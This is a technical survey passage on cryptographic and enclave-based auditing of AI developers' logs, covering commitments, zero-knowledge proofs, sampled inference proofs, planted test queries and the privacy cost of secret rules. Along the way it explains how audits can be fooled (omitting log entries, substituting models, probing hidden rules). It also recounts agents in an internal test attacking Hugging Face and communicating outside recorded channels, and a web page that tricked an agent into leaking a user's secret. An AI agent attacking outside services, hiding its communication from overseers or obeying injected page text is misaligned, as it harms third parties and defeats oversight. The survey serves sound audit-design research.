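A dishonest developer could publish the root of its true log and then feed different events into the check. A checking program in an enclave can easily prevent this by hashing the log it receives and comparing the result with the published root. The same check is much slower in secure computation, because the parties have to compute the hash on hidden bits. A standard hash takes tens of thousands of gates, far more than most of the rules discussed here need.

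Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, found a way around the hash. Their system, Arc, audits machine-learning models that several parties train or use under secure computation. It treats the data as the coefficients of a polynomial. To keep the numbers small, suppose the data are 5, 2 and 7, and we keep only remainders after division by 101:

1. When the data are first used, their owner forms the polynomial g(B) = 5B + 2B² + 7B³ and publishes a polynomial commitment, a short value that fixes it.
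2. At the audit, the owner secret-shares the three numbers among the computers that will run the check.
3. The computers choose a random point, say 10, and work out g(10) from their shares. They only have to add and to multiply by public numbers, so each can do its part alone. Together they get 79.
4. The owner proves that the polynomial it committed to also has the value 79 at that point.

If the owner had shared 5, 3 and 7 instead, the computers would have got 78. Two different polynomials of this size can agree at three points at most. Arc uses numbers of about 250 bits, so the chance that two different polynomials agree at a random point is negligible, even for long data. Arc also adds a random number to the result, because g(10) itself would reveal something about the data.

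Arc added only 11 minutes to the 5.4 days it took to train BERT, a language model with 85 million parameters, under secure computation for one pass over 2,500 samples. Ordinary hashing would have added 1.1 days, and an older kind of commitment would have added 16 weeks. These figures are partly extrapolated and assume semi-honest computers on a fast local network.

Each training run or prediction in Arc produces a receipt with signed commitments to the data, the model and the result. A client can keep the receipt and ask for an audit much later. If a party then supplies something different from what it used originally, the check fails and identifies that party.

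Arc runs on MP-SPDZ, the software that Karimi and colleagues used for their three-computer monitoring protocol, so the two could probably be combined. The auditor's computers could then verify that they were checking the sealed events, and the developer still wouldn't need to see the rule. Nobody appears to have built this yet.

### Proving compliance without showing the log

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can show that a statement about hidden data is true and reveal nothing else about the data. A small example uses powers and remainders after division by 23, where 4⁵ leaves 12. Suppose the developer wants to prove that it knows the exponent behind 12 without giving away that it is 5:

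1. The developer picks a random number, 3, and sends 4³, which leaves 18.
2. The auditor sends back a random challenge, say 2.
3. The developer answers with 3 + 2 × 5 = 13.
4. The auditor checks that 4¹³ equals 18 × 12². Both leave 16, so it accepts.

The random 3 hides the 5 in the answer (real systems also reduce the answer to a remainder, so that its size reveals nothing). A developer that didn't know the exponent could prepare a first message that works for one challenge, but it would have to guess that challenge in advance. Real systems have so many possible challenges that a correct guess is extremely unlikely. The auditor learns only that the developer knows the exponent, because anyone who picks the challenge beforehand can make up an equally convincing exchange without knowing the exponent. The same simulator argument is used to prove the monitoring protocols secure.

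Newer systems do this for whole computations. In a log audit, the developer would prove that it knows a log with the published root and that the circuit for this rule gives 0 on every entry. The developer can also derive the challenge from a hash of its own first message, which turns the exchange into a single file that anybody can check later.

Such a proof has two advantages over the garbled circuits of Henzinger and colleagues. A dishonest developer can't fake the proof, but could send a fake garbled circuit whose flag is always 0. A regulator or a court can also check the same proof file, so nobody has to take the auditor's word for the result.

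The developer has to know the rule to make a zero-knowledge proof, because it does so by running the rule's circuit on its own log. These proofs therefore only suit cases where the log is private and the developer is allowed to see the rule.

### Commit first, disclose the rule later

An auditor can keep its rule secret until the developer has committed to the log. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order to test models whose weights are secret. The auditor first announces what it will measure, such as how well the model predicts text. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test texts, so it can't retrain the model to suit them. Finally, the developer proves what score the committed weights achieve.

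Liang and colleagues timed the main operations of such a proof, but not a complete proof. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second.

For a log, the same order might work like this:

1. Every hour, the developer sends the root of its log to an independent party.
2. At the start of the quarter, the auditor writes a rule and publishes a salted hash of it.
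3. At the end of the quarter, the auditor reveals the rule and the salt, and everyone checks them against the hash.
4. The developer proves that the quarter's log satisfies the rule.
5. If it supplies no valid proof by a deadline, the auditor records a failure.

The second step stops the auditor from writing a rule around something it heard about during the quarter. The deadline is necessary because a developer that can't make a false proof can still blame a software fault for not producing a proof. The published roots should also come with the number of entries, so that the developer can't prove the rule for only part of the log.

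The auditor's rule stays secret for only one use. After that, the developer can train its models to satisfy the rule, so a pass in the following quarter means less. The auditor therefore needs a steady supply of new rules, but two rules against the same harm will often look alike. It could make the supply last longer by committing to twenty rules and revealing three at random each quarter. The developer also learns the result before the auditor does and can find the exact event that broke the rule, whereas the hidden-specification protocol need not reveal either to the developer.

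The log must already contain everything the rule needs when the developer seals it. Suppose the rule depends on whether an agent misled its reviewer, but the log has no label for this. The developer would have to add the label after reading the rule, and could choose a lenient classifier to produce it. To prevent this, both sides would have to agree on the classifier beforehand, and the developer would have to prove that it ran that classifier on the sealed text. Such a proof covers every calculation in the classifier's neural network and takes far more work than a proof about a few logic gates.

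This method seems best for rules the auditor would be willing to publish eventually. A hidden-specification protocol with an Arc-style check on its inputs would be better for a proxy the auditor wants to use for years, but somebody would need to build one.

### Did the named model produce the text?

Even a sealed log with the right number of entries may contain another model's answers. A developer might run a newer, less tested model and record an approved model's answers. To rule this out, the developer could commit to the approved model's weights once and then prove that each answer came from them.

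*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) splits this proof into one for each layer of the language model. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, and a hash chain links the proofs so that the developer can't change the numbers in between. The proofs for a 12-layer model total about 83 KB. They hide the weights from the auditor and can also hide the user's prompt, though the developer still sees the prompt.

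These proofs are slow to make. The largest complete layer Wang tested used 128 numbers per token and took 94 seconds to prove. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, uses 768. Wang projects that proving GPT-2's 12 layers would take about 14 minutes, assuming a speed-up from graphics processors that the experiments did not measure.

Proving only a random sample of the work is faster. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, have the developer commit to the numbers at every boundary between chunks of the model. The auditor then chooses which chunks the developer must prove. The first and last chunks are always included, because they connect the proof to the prompt and the answer. Here are their results for two models:

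| Model | Chunks proved | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 7 of 47 | 277 s | 1.7 s |
| TinyLlama | 47 of 47 | 1,256 s | 17.7 s |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 5 of 163 | 1,259 s | 46.3 s |

In the last row, the auditor chose only three of the five chunks at random. If the developer had falsified a single chunk, the auditor would have had a 3 in 161 chance, or about 2%, of catching it. The proving time also excludes the time spent running the model in the whole-number arithmetic that the proof requires. Lim and Yong put that at 97.4% of the total, which implies about 13 hours for a text of at most eight tokens.

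The developer must not be able to predict the sample. *VeriLLM* (2025), which checks models run by a network of independent computers, derives its sample from a hash of all the participants' commitments. If a single developer supplied all the commitments, it could keep altering them slightly until the sample missed the false part. Each attempt took Lim and Yong about 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2. An auditor should therefore pick the sample itself after the developer has committed, or use a public source of random numbers.

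Lim and Yong also prove only the output of a whole-number copy of the model. They note that this isn't evidence that an earlier run of the ordinary model took place. For TinyLlama, the copy and the ordinary version chose the same next token about 85% of the time. Lim and Yong don't claim that their proofs are zero-knowledge, so the proofs might leak something about the weights.

### Random audits that allow for rounding

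A model running on ordinary hardware rounds its numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so an honest developer can't always reproduce an old answer exactly. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, measure the size of the difference instead of requiring a perfect match:

1. The developer commits to the full-precision version of its model.
2. While answering a query, it records the scores behind each choice of token. It sends the user a commitment to these records along with the answer.
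3. The auditor poses as an ordinary user, then reveals itself and asks for a proof of the answer it has just received.
4. The developer re-runs the query at full precision, forcing the model to make the same token choices, and proves how far the new scores differ from the recorded ones.

For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the difference exceeded a set threshold on 0.017% of tokens in honest runs, 1.7% when the developer saved money by using less precise numbers, and 11% when it used a smaller model. At thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 1 in 100,000, auditing a single answer detected a substituted model 42% to 99% of the time, but detected less precise numbers only 1% to 10% of the time. To detect the less precise numbers, the auditor would need many queries, about 3,000 in one worked example.

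Keeping the records slowed the service by no more than 1%. The records take up about 1 KB per token, hundreds of times more than the text itself. An agent's run of five million tokens would produce around 5 GB, which a developer could store for a while but perhaps not for every run indefinitely.

Guo and colleagues say in their paper's summary that the method works without trusted hardware, but their prototype made its proofs in an Intel enclave, and each proof took 400 to 900 times as long to produce as the original answer. They also assume that a developer who cheats does so to save money and on at least 10% of queries, so a developer hiding a single embarrassing run would probably escape detection.

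### Recording an action before it happens

An enclave can also record a model's work as it happens. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran an agent inside an enclave with a guardrail, a public program that screens the agent's inputs and answers. For each answer, the enclave signs a statement that includes a hash of the code and a hash of the question and answer, so a user can confirm that the guardrail ran. The system detected all 210 attempts to alter the guardrail, the answer or the signed statement. It made the agent 25% to 38% slower.

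Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise this as proof of safety. One of the guardrails they used caught only 54% of unsafe content, and a developer can practise evading it because the code is public. The tests also could not confirm which model ran, because the agent sent its questions to GPT-5.1 over the internet. The enclave could verify the guardrail's code but not what ran on OpenAI's servers.

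CORDE, the system that Shiina and colleagues built, goes further towards a complete record. It runs a model and its agent in an enclave and lets users' data leave only after a ledger in a second enclave confirms that it has recorded the exact contents, the recipient and the reason. The developer therefore can't disclose data first and decide later whether to log the disclosure.

Users can also tell whether any entries are missing. The ledger numbers each user's entries from 1. When a user requests the list, they supply a new random number, and the ledger signs it together with the latest entry number, so an old reply can't be reused. If the latest entry number is 40, the user must receive 40 valid entries. To prevent a split view, the agent's enclave sends the user the identity of the ledger it writes to, and the user checks that the list comes from that ledger.

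Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks in which an agent made frequent calls to outside services. The ledger added 0.44% to the average time per task, though the percentage is low partly because the model itself took over two minutes per task. They also compared the ledger with records kept separately on the services' side, and all 13,402 tool requests matched one to one.

CORDE shows users where their data went, but an auditor could probably use the same design to check safety rules about messages, payments or file transfers. The auditor would have to trust the enclaves and the code that forces every disclosure through the ledger. The ledger would also cover only the agents that run inside the system. If a developer ran another agent on an ordinary machine, the ledger would not record it, even though it would still be complete and correct for the agents inside.

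### Looking for what is missing

To find activity that never reached the log, an auditor needs evidence from outside the log. It can create some by using the developer's product as an ordinary customer and keeping a copy of each conversation. Later it asks the developer to prove, with a few hashes from the tree, that the sealed log contains those conversations.

This works only if the developer can't recognise the test queries. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta had tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements, run the same searches itself, and deleted what it found. Godinot and colleagues calculate that in a fairness audit with 400 recognisable queries, a developer could hide a gap of one percentage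 point between two groups by changing two answers.

They also give a formula for the chance that planted queries expose such tampering. Adapted to missing log entries, it reads:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × f)ᵏ

Here f is the share of conversations that the developer leaves out, k is the number of test queries, and q is the chance that a test query passes for a real one. If the developer omits 10% of conversations and all 30 test queries pass for real ones, the auditor has a 96% chance of finding at least one gap. If each query has only a one in five chance of passing for real, the chance of finding a gap falls to 45%.

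The auditor in IMMACULATE reveals itself when it asks for a proof, so it needs a new identity each time. Godinot and colleagues avoid this with private information retrieval, which lets someone fetch an item from a database without the owner learning which one. An auditor could fetch its proofs from the hash tree this way and reuse its test accounts in the next audit.

Test queries can't reach agents that work only inside the company. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running an internal test, which no customer could have sampled. For such agents, the auditor has to rely on records that other people or machines already hold.

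Users can help the auditor find missing entries. In both Arc and IMMACULATE, they receive a commitment or receipt with each answer. If a receipt has the developer's signature but its entry is missing from the sealed log, the user can prove the omission. The auditor can also compare the log with reports from the services that agents contact. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the intruders on 13 July 2026, and METR found that OpenAI's transcripts were consistent with this. METR also picked 100 messages at random from the agents' shared message board and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. The reviewers concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity, but that agents had also communicated in places the board's records didn't cover. OpenAI had supplied both the board's records and the transcripts, so the test was better at catching accidental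 gaps than deliberate ones.

Network equipment could fill some of the remaining gaps. A device at the edge of a data centre can count connections and record their time, destination and size without reading their contents. If it records 5,000 outgoing connections from the agents' machines in an hour and only 4,000 match entries in the log, the developer would have to account for the other 1,000. This works only if someone other than the developer controls the device and all traffic leaving the data centre passes through it. There seems to be no published test of this method on an AI developer's logs. The device would also miss any violation that stays inside the network, such as deleting a file without approval.

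On-site checks would be the final safeguard. An auditor could compare the list of machines that send log entries with purchase records, electricity use and the software that assigns jobs to processors. It could also start a harmless agent on a randomly chosen machine and see whether its actions appear in the log. The developer would have to explain any large amount of computing unaccounted for, although much of it would be training runs and ordinary research. Level 4 in the scheme from Brundage and colleagues would first require this kind of machine inventory. A single unlogged machine would still be hard to find, because one agent uses very little of a large developer's computing power.

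## What do the answers reveal, and who checks the secret rule?

Even with a true log and a secure protocol, the auditor learns something about the log from every flag. In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues distinguish input privacy, which lets a party process data without being able to read them, from output privacy, which prevents anyone from working backwards from the results to the data. Garbled circuits, secret sharing, homomorphic encryption and enclaves provide only input privacy. Karimi and colleagues therefore promise to hide only what can't be deduced from the flag.

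### How much a yes or no can reveal

Suppose a developer has a billion users, and one of them used its chatbot to leak a document. To find this person, an auditor could write a rule that raises the flag if the leaker's account number is in the upper half of the range. Each later rule would halve the remaining range. Thirty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2³⁰ cases, or about 1.07 billion, so thirty rules would identify the leaker even if every run of the protocol were perfectly secure.

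An auditor who already has a name can learn from a single answer whether that person asked about abortion. Capping the number of answers therefore limits how much the auditor learns, but not how sensitive that information is.

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, describes a system with such a cap. A language model in an enclave answers an outsider's questions about private data, and a filter lets through only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Choosing one of four answers conveys at most two bits, so K questions reveal at most:

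K × log₂ 4 = 2K bits

Rowstron suggests a cap of about 40 questions per session, or 80 bits. One session can't reveal a whole 256-bit encryption key, let alone a model's weights. But four sessions allow 320 bits, so the cap should cover all sessions together. An 80-bit cap also does little to protect identities, because 33 bits are enough to single out anyone on Earth. Rowstron also suggests making every answer take the same amount of time, perhaps 20 minutes, but did not build this.

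### One flag per event, per day or per audit

Henzinger and colleagues leave the length of a round open. They suggest a second for autopilots, a day for banks and a month for hospitals. Suppose an agent's log grows by 1,000 events a day for 90 days. The most the auditor could learn from one rule is:

| When the auditor gets a flag | If the check always continues | If it stops at the first violation |
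|---|---|---|
| After every event | 90,000 bits | 16.5 bits |
| After every day | 90 bits | 6.5 bits |
| Once, after 90 days | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The last column is much smaller because a check that stops has few possible outcomes. With a flag after every event, it can stop at any of 90,000 places or not at all, so it reveals at most log₂ 90,001, or about 16.5, bits. The protocol by Karimi and colleagues stops this way. An honestly written safety rule would reveal much less than these limits, since nearly all of its flags would be 0.

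A single flag per quarter reveals the least, but the auditor might not learn of a violation for three months. A daily flag seems a reasonable compromise for most rules. The circuit would need a memory bit that stays at 1 after a violation, and the parties would reveal this bit only at the end of the day. In the garbled-circuit protocols, the developer could do this by sending the meanings of the flag's labels only with the day's last event. The check would take as much computing as before.

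### The same check with a different target

A rule that the developer can't see might have nothing to do with safety. *Auditor-in-a-Box*, the LessWrong post presenting the project of that name, points out that a classifier looking for "bioweapon synthesis" is the same system as one looking for "political affiliation". Only the description of what to look for differs, and the people being monitored can't see it.

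Cryptography makes it harder for the developer to notice a secret rule being used for political surveillance. In the hidden-specification protocol, the developer sees that the restricted-file rule has nine gates and one bit of memory. The auditor could connect the same gates to other fields of the event to flag anyone who reads about an opposition party and then sends a message. The developer could not tell the two rules apart, because the protocol is designed to hide which fields a rule uses.

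An overseer that knows more than anyone else can misuse what it knows, so somebody has to oversee the overseer. Bluemke and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. The people at risk are mostly the developer's users, who take no part in the protocol.

The simplest protection is for the developer to leave out fields that no safety rule should need, such as names and locations. This doesn't require trusting the auditor. But the remaining fields can often reveal what was left out. A rule about outgoing messages needs the recipient's address, for example, and an address at a political party's headquarters can reveal a good deal about the sender's politics.

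### Input filter, query, output filter

*Auditor-in-a-Box* proposes checking the hidden rule itself. In its main example, an AI company wants to monitor a customer's conversations for misuse, so the company has the auditor's role and the customer has the secrets to protect. The two sides sign a plan that includes a public monitoring policy. The company keeps the conversations, but in a form that only the enclave can decrypt. Each check then has three stages:

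1. **Input filter.** The company submits a secret prompt, such as a description of messages to flag. An open-weight model in the enclave compares the prompt with the public policy and answers "valid" or "invalid". If the answer is "invalid", the check ends there.
2. **Query.** The model applies the approved prompt to the decrypted conversations.
3. **Output filter.** Ordinary code searches the result for personal data and blocks any figure based on fewer than three items. A further check compares the result with the policy. The company sees the result only if it passes.

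In one demonstration, the company can ask only what percentage of a user's conversations are about work. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a workshop paper on the same idea, adds that changing the scope requires new signatures from both sides.

The output filter is the most dependable stage because it can rely on ordinary code. The input filter depends on the judgement of an open model, so the company can practise getting prompts past it. For example, the company might submit a prompt that looks for "threats to biological laboratories, including planned gatherings outside them". This sounds like a biosecurity check but would also catch peaceful protesters. No one has seriously tried to break the prototype. It also lets anyone sign in as either party and see both sides' data, which is fine for a demonstration but not for real logs.

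### Can a scope check keep the rule secret?

The input filter can keep a prompt's exact wording secret, since the customer learns only that the prompt passed. But the customer knows the policy, so they know roughly what the prompt is about. A narrow policy, such as "agents sending restricted files outside", prevents most abuse but reveals most of the rule, while a broad one, such as "risks to safety", hides the rule well but permits almost anything.

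This trade-off applies to any scope check. If the policy permits only a thousand rules, the developer knows that the hidden rule is one of them and can train its models against all of them. That may be less of a problem than it sounds, because a model that satisfies a thousand different tests for the same harm has probably become safer.

A scope check can work without a language model. A regulator could approve 500 rules, put them in a hash tree and publish the root. The auditor would give a zero-knowledge proof that its rule is in the tree, without showing which one. It could also prove that its circuit ignores certain fields. The monitoring protocols include no such proofs, and adding them would require a way to link each proof to the circuit the auditor actually runs. This approach suits conditions that a program can test, such as "uses no account numbers". It can't establish that a new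 rule is about safety unless a person or a model has read the rule first.

### Asking someone else to approve the rule

A third party could read the rule and certify that it is within scope. The developer and its users would then have to trust the third party's judgement, and the auditor would have to trust it to keep the rule secret. Bluemke and colleagues suggest that sensitive uses of a model could require approval from several parties, and the same could apply to secret rules. A safety regulator and a civil-liberties group would probably notice different problems, but each additional reader might leak the rule.

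There is a close precedent in the detection of child abuse images on encrypted services. A service compares users' images with a secret list, and users worry that somebody could add political material to it. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed three kinds of proof for such systems:

- Outside groups have approved the list.
- A particular lawful image is not on the list.
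- Users will eventually hear about false matches.

The second proof could be useful for AI logs. A developer could supply a set of plainly harmless events, including some political conversations, and ask the auditor to prove that none of them raises the flag. An abusive rule could still pass if it targeted something not in the set. The developer could also learn about the rule by choosing its examples cleverly, so an independent group should choose them.

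The auditor also shouldn't be able to replace an approved rule with another. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023) describes a blocklist whose operator records entries in an append-only hash tree, which outsiders can check without seeing the content. If a check on an entry fails, the user's device treats the content as harmless. A log check could similarly ignore any flag from a rule whose hash isn't in the public record.

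Limiting the language in which the auditor writes its rule requires less trust, because the protocol enforces the limit. The circuit that Koll and colleagues built accepts any formula about the numbers in the record, up to a set depth. For AI logs, the two sides could allow only rules about the order and number of tool calls. An auditor could hardly use such a rule to find out how somebody votes, but it couldn't use one to look for deception either.

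### Minimum groups and added noise

Some audits need a count or a rate instead of a flag. A common safeguard is to release a figure only if it covers enough people, say three or more, but two permitted figures can together reveal what neither reveals alone. Suppose an audit reports that 40 of a company's 100 users discussed a strike, and that 39 of the 99 users other than Alice did. Both figures are well above the threshold, but the difference between them shows that Alice discussed it.

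Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each figure. It requires that one person's data barely change the chance of any result:

P(result with Alice's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without Alice's data)

The same must hold with the two sides swapped, and for every other person. A small ε means strong privacy. For a simple count, the usual method adds noise that averages 1/ε in size. If ε is 0.5, the two figures would each be off by about 2 on average, so a difference of 1 would reveal little about Alice. Any single result would be at most 1.65 times as likely with her data as without. But ε adds up over repeated questions. After ten questions the ratio could reach e⁵, or about 148, so the auditor needs a fixed budget here too.

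Google researchers have applied this to chatbot conversations. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system in which language models process users' data in enclaves, which release only noisy totals. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) present *Urania*, which groups conversations by topic and summarises each group from noisy keyword counts. They found it more robust in a privacy test than a similar method without noise. Both systems are for learning how people use AI, not for checking whether a developer broke a rule.

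Differential privacy would also work for rules about rates, such as "at most 2% of requests may skip review". With 100,000 requests, the limit is 2,000, and an error of 2 hardly matters. If one user could make up to 50 requests, the noise would have to be 50 times as large, but it would still affect the result only when the count is near the limit.

Differential privacy doesn't work for rules that a single event can break. Suppose the only violation is in Alice's data. By the formula above, including her data can multiply the chance of a flag by at most e^ε. If ε is 0.5 and the check raises a false alarm 1% of the time, it will detect the violation less than 2% of the time. An auditor looking for one forbidden act has to accept that a flag will reveal something about whoever was involved.

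### How a developer could work out the rule

Results can also reveal the auditor's secret rule. Suppose one event raises the flag, another doesn't, and they differ in 300 fields. The developer could copy half of these fields from the first event into the second and run the check again. The result would show which half to search next. After nine tests, the developer would have found a field that the rule depends on.

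To work out the secret rule by probing, the developer needs to see the results and be free to submit invented events. In the protocol of Karimi and colleagues, both sides learn the flag in every round, which makes probing easier. The hidden-specification protocol of Henzinger and colleagues can keep the flag from the developer. But the auditor will eventually want to act on a violation, and the developer will then learn that something in its log broke the rule. Checking only sealed log entries would prevent the developer from inventing events afterwards, but the developer could still have an agent perform test actions and log them truthfully.

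Similarity scores reveal more about a secret rule than flags do. SealCall, which compares encrypted tool calls with secret unsafe examples, returns a similarity score for each example to whoever holds the key. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a key holder who can choose the queries can recover the examples. Suppose a secret example is the vector (0.6, 0.8). The query (1, 0) gives a score of 0.6 and (0, 1) gives 0.8, so two queries reveal the whole vector. For vectors of 256 numbers, 256 queries would reveal every example, because each query returns a score for all of them. At SealCall's measured speed of 0.176 seconds per query, this would take about 45 seconds.

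The developer may not need special queries. If the vectors for 256 ordinary events are different enough, their scores give 256 linear equations for the 256 unknown numbers in each example. A developer that followed the protocol exactly and kept its scores could solve them. It would get vectors rather than text, but it could use them to test whether a new message would match. Luo and colleagues accept this because the key holder is trusted in their design. They write that protecting the examples from the key holder would need a protocol that returns only a prescribed result.

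Replacing the scores with a single flag would slow this kind of probing but not stop it. The auditor could also limit the number of checks, report results in batches, and retire a rule after a set number of answers.

### Contesting a flag

*Auditor-in-a-Box* allows two kinds of appeal against a false alarm. The flagged party can make a small correction to the data, such as fixing a typo, and run the check again. Or it can propose a second question whose answer would clear it. For example, if the check flagged the name of a public figure, the party might ask whether the name belongs to an internal product.

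Both kinds of appeal can also be used to probe the rule, because each attempt produces another answer. The project's public ledger exposes repeated appeals and records rejected queries, so it would show a monitor testing the limits of the policy. It leaves out the raw data. For a successful appeal, a model in the enclave writes a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." Even a summary this short is an additional output that could leak information.

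The designers argue that the check can be more sensitive because appeals correct false alarms. This seems optimistic for AI logs. At the false-alarm rate Kekatos and colleagues found on AgentDojo, a thousand harmless runs would lead to about 290 appeals, and each would take staff time and reveal a little more about the log.

### How much to open

An investigator who receives a flag needs to know what went wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic handle this very differently for their business customers. Anthropic requires customers who want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for misuse across related conversations and OpenAI sees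 only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI began rolling it out on 22 September, according to the consultancy Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*.

In OpenAI's system, the customer receives the full alert and decides what to share if it wants to appeal or help an investigation. The exception is images flagged as possible child abuse, which OpenAI keeps for human review because the law requires it to report such material. The system works well for an innocent customer with a false alarm. A guilty customer has no reason to share anything, so OpenAI would have to decide from the category and severity alone whether to cut it off. An auditor of an AI developer would have the same problem if it received only flags.

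An investigation inside an enclave could fill part of this gap. Shiina and colleagues demonstrated one using invented data. A user told an agent a secret, and a malicious web page later tricked the agent into sending it to an outside address. The user found the leak in the log and gave the provider a short summary of the incident that left out the secret. A second agent then read the saved messages inside the enclave and reported that the web page had caused the leak. This report also left out the secret, and the system logged it before releasing it to the provider.

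*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post, proposes that the developer keep the readable evidence. The auditor could later demand that a random sample of it go into a secure environment, which would release findings only in an agreed format. In Rowstron's system, the enclave encrypts a detailed record of its reasoning so that only the developer being audited can read it. This helps the developer contest a wrong flag in court, but an auditor who suspects a wrong pass can't open the record without the developer's help.

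Sometimes a person will have to read the original entries, but rarely the whole log. In the worked example, event 5 raised the flag because an agent had read a restricted file at event 4 and nobody had given approval since. An investigator would need to see those two events, with hashes to prove that they came from the sealed log. The two sides should agree beforehand who may open such entries and on what evidence, since a developer facing a serious flag has a strong incentive to dispute those terms. This part of the field is still immature. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali's conference talk about OpenAI's work in this area, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges.

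### Does private monitoring make surveillance easier?

Critics argue that these tools would make it politically easier to monitor everyone. Governments and companies that want to read people's conversations could present the system as protecting privacy, build it with strict limits and loosen them later. By then the logs and the checking software would exist, and a new law could compel both sides to sign a broader plan. *Auditor-in-a-Box* concedes part of this argument. Its scheme keeps encrypted logs where a zero-retention contract would have kept none, and poor security could expose them.

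Gloria Z considers losing personal privacy in the name of AI governance one of the worst possible outcomes, but suggests that we may not have to choose between verification and privacy. Companies already monitor conversations, and users mostly have to trust what the company says it looks for. If an enclave runs only what a signed policy allows, users or their representatives can check the limits themselves. This would make it much harder for a curious employee to read a celebrity's chats or for a manager to quietly widen the search.

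This reply is convincing where private checks replace logs that staff can read. It is much weaker where the logs would otherwise have been deleted, or where the checks introduce monitoring that nobody would have accepted without them. Requiring two signatures protects users only if at least one signer is willing to refuse. In an audit of an AI developer, both signers might gain from a broader rule, and neither represents the users. Requiring a third signature from a privacy regulator would help, although a government determined to widen the rule could pressure the regulator too.

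## How much time, memory and data traffic would a real audit need?

Nobody seems to have published how much time, memory and data traffic it takes to privately check a real AI developer's log, so most of the totals below are published times for a single event multiplied by a million. This assumes that one set of machines checks a log of a million events one after another.

| Method and task | Time per event | Time for a million events | Traffic for a million events |
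|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled circuit with a hidden rule, door counter | 18.94 s | 219 days | about 4 TB |
| Secret sharing, 10 doors | 0.070 s | 19 hours | 13 GB |
| Secret sharing, 1,000 locks | 1.27 s | 15 days | 3.6 TB |
| Encrypted similarity, agents' tool calls | 0.176 s | 2 days | about 460 GB |

The rows come from different tasks on different machines, so they show rough magnitudes and can't be used to rank the methods. Henzinger and colleagues used a laptop for the first row, Karimi and colleagues used three computers for the next two, and Luo and colleagues used one processor thread for the last, which is the only row that involves records of AI agents. The methods also protect different things. Only the garbled circuit hides the whole rule. With secret sharing, all three operators see the rule, and with encrypted similarity, whoever holds the key sees the scores.

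The 219 days are mostly due to the size of the door-counter rule, which has 7,127 gates. The larger of the blood-sugar rules has 118 gates and took 0.24 seconds per event, or less than three days for a million events. Many rules about approvals and forbidden tools would probably be closer in size to that blood-sugar rule.

A million events is also small for a popular chatbot. If a service produced 100 million events a day, secret sharing at 0.07 seconds per event would take 81 days to process each day of logs. The auditor could keep up by running 81 sets of three computers in parallel, which is a lot of hardware but well within a large audit's resources. The garbled circuit would need about 22,000 laptops to keep up.

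### Where the traffic comes from

In the hidden-specification protocol, the developer sends four encrypted rows for each gate. With a 1,024-bit prime, each row contains a 1,024-bit label and 100 bits of padding, so the traffic per event is:

4 × 1,124 bits = 4,496 bits = 562 bytes per gate

562 bytes × 7,127 gates = 4.0 MB

The developer also sends one label for each of the event's 640 bits, which adds 0.08 MB. A million events therefore need about 4.1 TB, or about 10 TB in the less compact format from Karimi's thesis. Henzinger and colleagues show their message sizes only as plots, but they report that size grows in proportion to the number of gates, as it does here.

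This method sends 4.1 MB every 19 seconds, or less than 2 megabits per second. Almost any office connection can manage that, so the network does not slow the method down. Secret sharing sends far less data, but network delays affect it more because the computers have to wait for one another's messages.

The 13 GB for secret sharing may be too low, because it is unclear whether the 4,500 triples listed for 10 doors cover one event or many. If they cover only one event, sending a single 128-bit number per triple would add 72 GB per million events.

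For encrypted similarity, each query takes 0.331 MB and each reply 0.131 MB. Luo and colleagues keep the reply this small by packing all the scores together. Without packing, each reply would take 3.761 MB, and a million events would need about 4.1 TB, the same as the garbled circuit.

### Memory and storage

A check that sends terabytes of data needs far less memory than that, because both sides can delete an event's messages once they have the flag. For the door counter, the auditor needs to hold only the current 4.1 MB message and about 2 MB of secret exponents. It also sends a set-up message of about 2.8 MB once. All of this fits easily on the 16 GB laptop that Henzinger and colleagues used.

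Storage becomes a problem when the parties prepare material in advance. A developer that garbled a million door-counter events overnight would have to keep 4 TB until the auditor was ready. With secret sharing, each computer would store 216 KB of triple shares per event, or 216 GB for a million events, if 4,500 triples cover one event. Encrypted similarity needs little prepared material, since the encrypted set of unsafe examples takes up only 5.3 MB.

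### Making the check cheaper

The easiest way to save time is to spread the work over more machines. Within one agent's session, the auditor has to open the garbled circuits in order, because each needs the memory label from the one before. But sessions are independent unless a rule links them, so running 200 sessions of equal length on 200 laptops would cut the 219 days to about 26 hours. The developer can garble every event at the same time, even within a session, because it chooses all its exponents itself.

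This doesn't reduce the total amount of computing, which is still 219 days, or about 5,300 machine-hours. Schnabl and colleagues paid $0.19 an hour for a four-core cloud machine in 2025. If such a machine were as fast as the laptop, the whole check would cost only about $1,000.

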